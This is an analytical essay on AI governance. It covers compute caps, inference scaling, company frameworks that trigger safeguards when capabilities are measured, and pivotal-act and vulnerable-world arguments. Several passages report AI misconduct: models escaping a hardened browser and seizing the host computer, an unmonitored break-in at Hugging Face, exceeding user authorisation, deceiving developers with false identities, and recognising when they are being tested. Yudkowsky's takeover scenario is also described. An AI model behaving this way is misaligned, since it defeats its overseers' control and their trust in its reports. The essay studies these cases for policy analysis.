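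Some evidence suggests that progress might slow under a cap even without research controls. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the computing power needed by a factor of only 20, compared with thousands in large runs. Most of the gain at large scale came from switching to the transformer design that modern language models use and from balancing model size and data better. If that is right, part of the measured progress came from building ever larger models, which a cap would stop. But as Epoch AI notes, the experiments used tiny models, and applying the results to 10^23 FLOP is a large extrapolation. The experiments also left out improvements in data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress.

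Data is a particular problem for MIRI's cap because the best existing models would stay in use. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. A developer under the cap could distill today's largest models. This would probably bring a small model closer to their abilities without surpassing them, but those models are already far more capable than what 10^24 FLOP normally produces.

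### Computation after training

A limit on training compute also leaves out the computation used to run a model. Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. Writing 100 million tokens, to try many approaches and check each one, takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. The answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is still 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

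Ansari argues that an ability which would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes this as a threat to the whole approach of regulating by training compute. It adds that many techniques for using extra computation stop helping after a point, so a GPT-4-level model might gain little from 100,000 times as much. The paper suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning.

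Training compute can therefore rank models in the wrong order. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an index of its research, lists a finding that GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

MIRI's draft allows people to keep running existing models on the assumption, made in August 2025, that those models could not do much to advance research towards superintelligence. That assumption looks weaker now. The same Epoch AI index reports that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier, which Epoch AI treats as a sign of help from AI. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control their use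 as well as their training, which would be more intrusive. Controls on use might also fail against the most important targets. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of monitoring or restricting the use of models and found none adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

### From precaution towards pre-emption

Like a pause, the cap on its own is precaution, because it halts a named process from outside. But it would also stop models that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and MIRI does not believe that even the frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI argues that waiting for evidence would be too late. If the first clear evidence is a model that can escape human control, that model will already have been trained. Delay would also make a cap harder to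 enforce, because there would be more chips, held by more owners.

This is a good reason to act before a dangerous model exists, but it doesn't justify every limit below the danger point. Developers have trained many models at 10^24 FLOP without catastrophe, so MIRI's case for forbidding more of them depends on methods improving. If the research restrictions stop that improvement, there will be less need for such a large margin, and if they fail, 10^24 will soon be too high. The figure makes most sense as a temporary limit, until it is clear whether the restrictions are working.

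The research restrictions are closer to pre-emption. A researcher who finds a way to train models with less computing power has not built a dangerous system and may never intend to. The draft would stop her because somebody else might use the method to build one. Her work creates a condition from which a threat could arise, but there is no determinate threat yet. The restriction therefore fits Anderson's description of pre-emption in its timing and in how indefinite the threat is, though I would not call it pre-emption outright because it still works by halting something.

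The draft's enforcement terms let a signatory act against any country or group, including countries that never signed, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. The signatory would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it could sabotage computers or bomb a data centre. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence, which they write "may require pre-emptive actions". Strategists would call most such attacks preventive rather than pre-emptive, because the imminent event would be a training run, not an attack.

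The draft's definitions make the power broader than it first appears, because signatories would assume that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A country outside the treaty would therefore count as pursuing superintelligence if it trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens to run a translation service. Meta released a model of that size for free in 2024. Any use of force would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and the treaty's council, initially the United States and China, would review it.

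This assumption is practical because inspectors can measure computation but not intentions. Unlike with the double conditional, anyone who doubts the accusation can check whether the training run took place and how large it was. But they cannot check the inference from a large training run to a plan for superintelligence, because the treaty settles that by definition.

The draft requires an attacker to state publicly what would make it stop, and to stop once the coalition certifies that the banned activity has ceased. The Bush administration set no condition this definite in Iraq. But a suspected country might struggle, as Saddam Hussein did, to prove a negative, because it can show inspectors the chips it has declared but cannot easily show that it has no others. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as a precedent, though the Iraq Survey Group's findings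 suggest that part of what the bombing was meant to destroy no longer existed.

A country outside the treaty might also respond to an attack by retaliating or moving its AI programme underground. Signatories would promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but that promise would not bind outsiders. For these reasons, the cap can be precautionary while enforcing it on outsiders comes close to pre-emption.

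### What would justify raising the cap

Most cap proposals explain more clearly how the limit would fall than how it would rise. Under *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for example, an international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change the limit immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Raising the limit would normally take longer, and either the United States or China could veto an increase.

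Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions altogether, including years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Barnett and Scher ask for "justified confidence" that development will not cause a catastrophe. Researchers could make progress on most of these conditions by studying existing models, so the halt is not designed to be permanent. But neither paper specifies how much success would be enough.

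A modest increase should need less evidence than lifting the cap. The draft already provides for tests of models trained within the limits, and MIRI thinks that predictions about larger models based on smaller ones might become fairly reliable if algorithms and data stopped improving. Researchers could train models at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP with the same methods, measure specific dangerous abilities, and predict the results at 2 × 10^24. If a supervised run at that size matched the prediction and the abilities remained well below an agreed danger level, there would be a case for raising the cap to 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

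This would not work if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly between one size and the next, or if a model hid what it could do. The first problem is less serious within the range of existing models, because developers have already gone well beyond 10^24 FLOP and evaluators know roughly what those models can do. Above that range, evaluators would not have this knowledge, and each increase would need stronger evidence than the last. Governments could write such a procedure into the treaty before it took effect, specifying the tests and the results that would oblige the council to vote on an increase. Without one, a country that benefited commercially from the cap could keep vetoing increases and claim to be acting out of caution.

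## Safeguards triggered by measured capabilities

MIRI wants to cap computing power because it believes nobody can know a model's abilities until after training. The largest AI companies are more hopeful and assume they can detect dangerous abilities by testing a model as they build it. They commit to capability-triggered safeguards, which are protective measures that a developer applies once tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability.

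Such a promise is an if-then commitment: if tests show ability X, then safeguard Y must be in place before the company trains the model further or releases it. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his version, the company also promises to wait if Y is not ready in time. Waiting is the hardest part for a company, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise to do so.

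### Three company frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The frameworks are voluntary, but legislators have borrowed from them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European AI Act among the laws that built on them.

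Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, covers chemical and biological weapons, AI that might sabotage the work people rely on it for, and the automation of research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Of its two capability levels, High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" and adds early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one.

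All three have a threshold for help with biological weapons.

| Framework | The model crosses the threshold if it | What should then be in place | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage | Filters on conversations, vetting of exempt users, protection against theft of the model | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
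| OpenAI, April 2025 (High) | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | The company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives people with low or medium resources enough extra help to cause severe harm | Security for the model and a reviewed argument that release is safe | Internal governance bodies |

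A company has to measure how much a model helps against some baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools people had in 2021. For its higher threshold, on weapons that nobody has made before, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is important because if a company compared each new model with the chatbots already on sale, every model would add only a little, and none might ever cross the threshold even though the total help had become enormous.

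### The first activation of ASL-3

Anthropic calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It first applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The decision is an example of how a company uses test results to choose safeguards.

The system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The first group's plans scored 25 percent on average and the second group's 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

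So the result was on the acceptable side, but the trial was too small to distinguish an acceptable model from a dangerous one. Each score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. With both scores at the edges of their margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12).

Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required an affirmative case that a model was well short of a threshold. Anthropic had been able to make that case for every earlier model but could not make it for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which it described as "precautionary and provisional". It said that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold.

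Other companies soon faced the same problem. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached the early-warning level for weapons of this type.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Claude Opus 4 was released, described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would stop training or deploying such models. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and removed this commitment.

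The current version splits what used to be one list of duties into two. One lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other, more demanding list sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" this list alone.

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the precaution is a collective action problem. The danger to the public comes from every developer's models together. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so the decision to give up the precaution was itself a response to a possible future event.

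The argument is reasonable up to a point, since a pause by just one of several close competitors would probably not delay dangerous AI by much. But each competitor can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. The usual solution is for each to promise to stop if the others will. An appendix to the policy contains two promises of roughly this kind. Anthropic would delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. If it had strong evidence that all competitors with such models had strong safety measures, it would also delay until it matched their precautions. A single competitor could release Anthropic from the first promise by being close behind, or from the second by having such a model without strong safety measures.

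In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new design's basic principle. His criticism is strong whatever one thinks of Anthropic's reasons, because competition was the most predictable pressure on the old commitment, and a commitment to stop is useful mainly when there are strong reasons to continue.

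In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly. That April, it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. However, an outsider who wanted that pause to continue would have no commitment to hold the company to.

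### OpenAI and the two Astra models

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

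By 1 September the doubt was gone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and taken control of the computer running it. In another test it had found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the meantime, OpenAI had held back some training, including a large run that it restarted on 28 August. It had also trained Astra to resist people who try to talk it into helping with attacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of such requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor.

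Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of the model as GPT-6 Astra. The broad release came 27 days after the first doubt. The Critical level required OpenAI to add protection, and the framework allowed the release once OpenAI judged that protection sufficient.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what its user had authorised and the other of whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

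These tests measure a tendency rather than an ability, so the case fits the if-then form only loosely. A company can put filters and security measures around a capable model, but those safeguards depend on the model not deceiving the people who supervise it. OpenAI had already written that models with Astra's hacking ability need a very high standard of alignment, meaning that they reliably do what their developers intend. On that view, alignment is one of the required safeguards, and GPT-6.1 lacked it.

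OpenAI gave up a release just before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. That is better evidence of sincerity than any policy document. But the decision was limited, because OpenAI will keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it works on the faults (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

### Prevention if the test is decisive, precaution if it is not

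An engineer who finds a crack in a boiler and orders a repair is practicing prevention, in Massumi's sense, rather than precaution. She has measured a known cause of explosions and is removing it. Environmental lawyers similarly distinguish a principle of prevention, for known risks, from a precautionary principle, for uncertain ones.

In their simplest form, capability-triggered safeguards are a kind of prevention, as in the boiler example. They assume that evaluators can assess the threat and that the developer can wait for the result. Prevention is not one of Anderson's three logics, which all concern futures that nobody has been able to measure. But the simple form applies only when a test gives a clear result, and in several of the most important cases the tests did not.

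| Decision | Evidence at the time | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests could not rule out the ability | Precaution |
| Restrictions on work with Astra, August 2026 | Tests could not rule out the ability | Precaution |
| Stronger safeguards for Astra's release, September 2026 | Tests showed the ability | Prevention |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests showed more deception and overreach than before | Prevention |
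| Anthropic's finding on automated research, November 2026 | A forecast about future models | Precaution |

The last case relied least on measurement. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company declared this threshold met in a securities filing of 10 November because of what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of double, from Anthropic's confidential figures for the summer. Most of METR's relevant researchers leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

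Acting on a forecast makes sense here because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark shows it. But forecasts can be less open to scrutiny than test results, which outsiders can check, at least in principle. Anthropic has withheld some of the forecasts on the grounds that they could help other developers move faster.

So the same rule can be preventive one month and precautionary another, depending on the default when a test is inconclusive. If the company must show that a model is below the threshold, an inconclusive test triggers the safeguard, and the rule is precautionary. If someone must instead show that the model is above the threshold, the company can release it after an inconclusive test. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been moving towards the precautionary approach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the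 day the company shelved GPT-6.1, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Aviation and nuclear power have similar requirements. OpenAI calls a rigorous version an aspiration for now.

OpenAI's "Preparedness Framework" is misleadingly named in Anderson's terms, because most of it sets conditions a model must meet before release, not plans for recovering from a disaster. A few of the company's measures do resemble preparedness, such as a team on call around the clock to respond to newly discovered ways past the safeguards. These measures are meant to catch a failure early and offer little help to a government or a hospital if an attack succeeds.

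Anderson describes a precautionary measure as constraining a process from outside. Under these frameworks, the company itself writes the threshold, runs the test, reads the result and decides whether its own response is good enough. Jackson thought OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 but still called it negligent to leave such decisions to any private company, because the next company, or the same one under more pressure, may decide differently. The frameworks treat continuing as the default and require evidence for stopping. That can be sensible, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever chooses the threshold.

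### Thresholds that move

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, and critics can cite several changes in its changelog. In October 2024 it downgraded one trigger, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, after finishing a round three days late. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security need not protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee trying to steal the model.

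Each change came with a reason, and some of the reasons are good. Anthropic argued that someone trying to build a weapon was more likely to trick the public version of a model than to recruit one of the few employees able to steal it. Rushed tests are worse than slower ones. Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports.

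An outsider can't easily tell whether a company revised its policy because it learned something or because it wanted weaker requirements. A revision made long before any model approaches the threshold is easier to trust than one made the week before a launch, because the company doesn't yet know which rules would suit it. By that standard, the May 2025 change looks bad even if the argument for it was sound.

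Competition is a more direct pressure. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* drew attention to a clause in the 2025 framework that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic may make a related argument, that its own models add little danger when other companies' models are already dangerous, but its board and the Trust must approve any decision that depends heavily on it. This argument undoes the fixed comparison with 2023, because a model far above the threshold can still appear to add little danger when compared with its rivals.

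A framework can also be so vague that it sets no definite standard to loosen. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify what level of assurance the safeguards must reach, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". When OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, it was applying a standard that it had largely left itself free to interpret.

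*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for these assessments. OpenAI says the team remains.

### What the tests miss

If a test misses a capability, the safeguard it should trigger never switches on. This happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. An unreleased model carried out the break-in during testing, while the company was not monitoring it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI believes the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

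OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on all models above a certain level of general ability. This is a cruder trigger, but it doesn't require anyone to predict a specific danger correctly. The company also began rewriting the framework, which it was still calling its foundation in May (OpenAI, 2026).

Tests of a model's tendencies are even less dependable. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face break-in to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-6 Astra's predecessor tried to in 56 percent of the tests. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, the British government's AI Security Institute published its own simulations. Jackson quotes the institute's finding that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher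 rate than earlier OpenAI models, and describes how Astra invented false identities to deceive software developers.

Both results may be accurate, because the two sets of tests put the model in different situations. The model also often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. The first result alone would have given decision-makers a much more reassuring picture than the second supports.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges similar weaknesses, including that its models might have stronger hidden abilities or notice tests more often than the company believes, and that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly as models grow. The first version of Anthropic's policy tried to deal with sudden jumps by requiring a buffer, so that a model would pass its tests only if it was about six times too small to be dangerous. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing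 could not support so exact a margin, though some margin was still needed.

### Why people who disagree can accept a conditional rule

Karnofsky defended if-then commitments on the grounds that people can agree on what to do if a danger appears without agreeing on how likely it is. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice make a weapon gives up little by promising safeguards if it does.

The invented figures used earlier for a pause show why this is attractive. A catastrophe costs 1,000 units, and a halt costs 10 and removes the risk. Now suppose that the company halts only if a test reports danger. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, m the chance that the test misses a dangerous model, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm over a harmless one. Then

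expected loss = p × m × 1,000 + [p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f] × 10

The first part is the loss from dangerous models that pass the test. The second is the loss from halting, whether the alarm is true or false. The results below assume a test that misses one dangerous model in five and wrongly flags one harmless model in ten.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Never halt | Always halt | Halt if the test reports danger |
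|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 11.4 |

A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1 percent would rather never halt, but the conditional rule raises her expected loss by only 0.2 units. For a worried person who puts it at 5 percent and would rather always halt, the rule adds only 1.4 units. They can therefore sign the same agreement even though their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of fifty. Under an unconditional pause, the sceptic's expected loss would be ten times what she expects from carrying on.

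The agreement depends heavily on the test's accuracy. If the test misses half of all dangerous models, the worried person's expected loss rises to about 26, more than twice the loss from always halting, and he has good reason to refuse the agreement. The calculation also assumes that the response to an alarm removes the danger, which is less certain if the company adds filters and continues instead of halting.

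Companies have to pay for testing under a conditional rule even if the danger never appears, and Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing costs. This is still much cheaper than a halt, so the defence of conditional rules mostly holds.

Two people who disagree about the danger can both rely on a conditional rule only if it specifies in advance which test counts and what score triggers what response. Otherwise they will disagree again when the results come in, and the company will decide who is right. Anthropic now writes that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. This may be an honest account of the science, but it leaves the sceptic and the worried person with much less to agree on.

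## Pivotal acts

Pauses, caps and company safeguards restrain the people who build AI, but a pivotal act would put one group of them in charge. The first group to have a powerful AI that it trusted would use it, in a single action, to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic one. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s.

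### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky's entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, uses the term for actions that make "a large positive difference a billion years later". He kept the definition narrow because he feared researchers would otherwise call any useful work pivotal on the grounds that it might help indirectly. For instance, someone studying unemployed truck drivers could argue that their research would improve the economy, which would make an arms race less likely.

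He explains the idea with a deck of cards in which most are ordinary and a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is a catastrophe, and the dealing goes on until an ace turns up. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal. One that raised the share from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would not be pivotal either.

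One of the entry's candidates is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal. They would have 10,000 years to work on alignment for every calendar year, so they would no longer need to hurry. Another is an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences, ideally only temporarily and with "acceptable amounts of collateral damage".

Most of the debate has been about stopping other projects. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky's stock example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI. He imagines an AI sending out microscopic machines to find them. He says he does not advocate this, because hunting down every chip would be needlessly difficult. He uses the example as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be.

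He also writes that every pivotal act he knows of is too far outside acceptable opinion to propose, so he picked an example he could disown. Readers can therefore tell from the example how much power he has in mind, but not what anyone would do with it.

### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky's first premise is that one misaligned superintelligence is enough to kill everyone. In his usual scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins. The mixture builds tiny machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at once. Since nobody would survive to learn from the mistake, developers have to succeed on their first try with an AI this dangerous.

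Some readers of *AGI Ruin* disputed this. One argued that humans dominate other animals mainly because they cooperate and accumulate knowledge, and that the first advanced AIs would face a civilisation that already does both. Another replied that AIs could cooperate far better than people, because they can copy themselves and read one another's code. A third doubted that early AIs could cooperate this way unless developers trained them to. The dispute also affects the proposed remedy, because if many AIs of similar strength would keep a hostile one in check, they could probably also stop a friendly one from disabling every other project.

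The second premise is that many groups will soon be able to build such an AI. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Five is a guess, but the rates of algorithmic progress given earlier support the general point. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a follower two years behind needs only a ninth of the computation the leader needed. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it needs a hundredth.

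Third, persuasion will not stop every AI developer. Yudkowsky's example in 2022 was Facebook's AI laboratory, whose leaders openly dismissed talk of safety. If every careful company held back, he argued, a careless one would still reach the same capability a little later. He allowed one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both chips and software.

History gives some reason to be less pessimistic. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, point to a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which the United States had tried during the Vietnam War to prolong the monsoon. The treaty seems to have curtailed further research. But weather weapons never promised profits on the scale of AI's, so this is only a modest precedent.

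Yudkowsky concludes that the first group with a safe AI must use it to stop other groups from building an unsafe one. He argues that a weak AI would not be enough, because if modest abilities were enough to stop everyone, people could do it today without AI. The AI would have to be able to kill everyone and reliably not do so. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can build such an AI in time, so he uses the pivotal act mostly as a standard for judging alignment research. He thinks most proposals fail it because they would work only on an AI too weak to carry out such an act.

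### Andrew Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, reported meeting at least a dozen people who seriously wanted an AI laboratory to shut down all the others by force. He used "force" to mean hacking, destroying hardware, running mass media campaigns against competitors, or threatening to do these things. He agreed with them that AI could cause human extinction and that someone would probably build unsafe AI if the world allowed it, but he rejected their conclusion that a laboratory should shut down the others by force.

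Much of his case concerns the years before the act. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude towards everyone else. They will find it hard to work with outsiders, and as the staff grows they will start to distrust one another. Some will leave and take the plan with them. Competitors will then fear for their property and even their safety, and a competitor that expects the winner to shut it down has a strong reason to win, so everyone takes more risks. When the AI is ready, the laboratory will be under pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can interfere, even though the AI might be deceiving its makers.

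Critch also denies that the laboratory has to act alone. He argues that long before it has a superintelligence, it will have AI with other surprising abilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who did not believe in the danger, and they can then help regulate AI. He wants humanity to be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for example with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse weapon that disables electronics, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan this. In a follow-up that June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposed reaching the same result through many acts by many institutions. He admitted that this would take a lot of coordination and might fail.

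One reader replied that the people Critch criticized had not made a logical mistake but were more pessimistic about convincing institutions such as the United Nations. The reader added that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another reader questioned whether anyone needed to stop the other projects, since a safe AI could develop vaccines, deter attackers and help governments cooperate. That reader later conceded that safety takes time, so a careful project might lose its lead to a careless one.

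Some critics also object that no single act has ever settled a problem of this kind. A comment under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* calls this argument weak because AI is new and need not follow earlier patterns. That is fair, but it also means that history is no evidence that such an act would work.

Events since 2022 partly support Critch's view. Governments and legislators have responded to evidence about AI, and in 2026 Amodei cited the attack by OpenAI's agents when he called for slower development. But the pessimists predicted only that institutions would do too little, and there is still no worldwide halt.

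Critch's argument that planning a pivotal act is itself harmful does not depend on how well institutions perform. A laboratory that intends to disable its competitors makes the race worse as soon as they find out. Supporters can answer only that the race is already so dangerous that this hardly matters, so their case depends on how likely a catastrophe would be without the act.

### Where the idea stands now

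MIRI no longer relies on an AI laboratory to prevent catastrophe. Since 2023 it has concentrated on policy and public communication, and it now argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, calls for a worldwide ban.

This is less of a reversal than it seems. Yudkowsky's 2022 argument already allowed for one exception, a halt to progress in both chips and software, though he treated it as close to a fantasy. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict both, and such a halt is now the organisation's main proposal, presumably because its researchers think it more likely than a solution to alignment in time.

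The strategy closest to a pivotal act today is a national project, described by Barnett and Scher, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses its lead to control AI development everywhere. Strategists call a lead of this size a decisive strategic advantage. Barnett and Scher reject the strategy and rate its risks of war, loss of control of the AI and lasting authoritarian rule all as high. But they report that some important decision-makers take it seriously, and cite 2024 essays by Amodei and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

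They also suggest that if such a project went ahead, it might be less dangerous to aim for one specific strategic ability than for a general superintelligence, because a more limited AI might be easier to control. Arbital treated nearly the same question as central: what could a limited AI do that would be enough? So even people who now oppose the plan still use this reasoning. In his 2026 essays, Amodei still warns against letting a dictatorship develop powerful AI first, but that is a much weaker position than wanting one democracy to disable everyone else.

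### Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a similar problem about technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

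To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and some people would have blown up cities. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

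His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He describes this condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake.
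- Human motives vary so widely that some people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

AI appears mostly in passing. In a note, Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence could force the leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Yudkowsky's third premise describes much the same dilemma.

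Bostrom considers several remedies and finds most of them partial. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction, for example, would do little if one such person were enough to cause it. A general solution would require new capacities for extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. His most extreme example of such policing is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what each wearer is doing, and an officer who sees something suspicious can send a drone or the police. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

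The global governance could come from a treaty organisation, a world government or, in theory, a single superpower strong enough to impose an emergency scheme on everyone else. The superpower option resembles a pivotal act carried out by a state instead of a laboratory. The main difference is that Bostrom's authorities would have to keep governing, while Yudkowsky hopes that one act will be enough.

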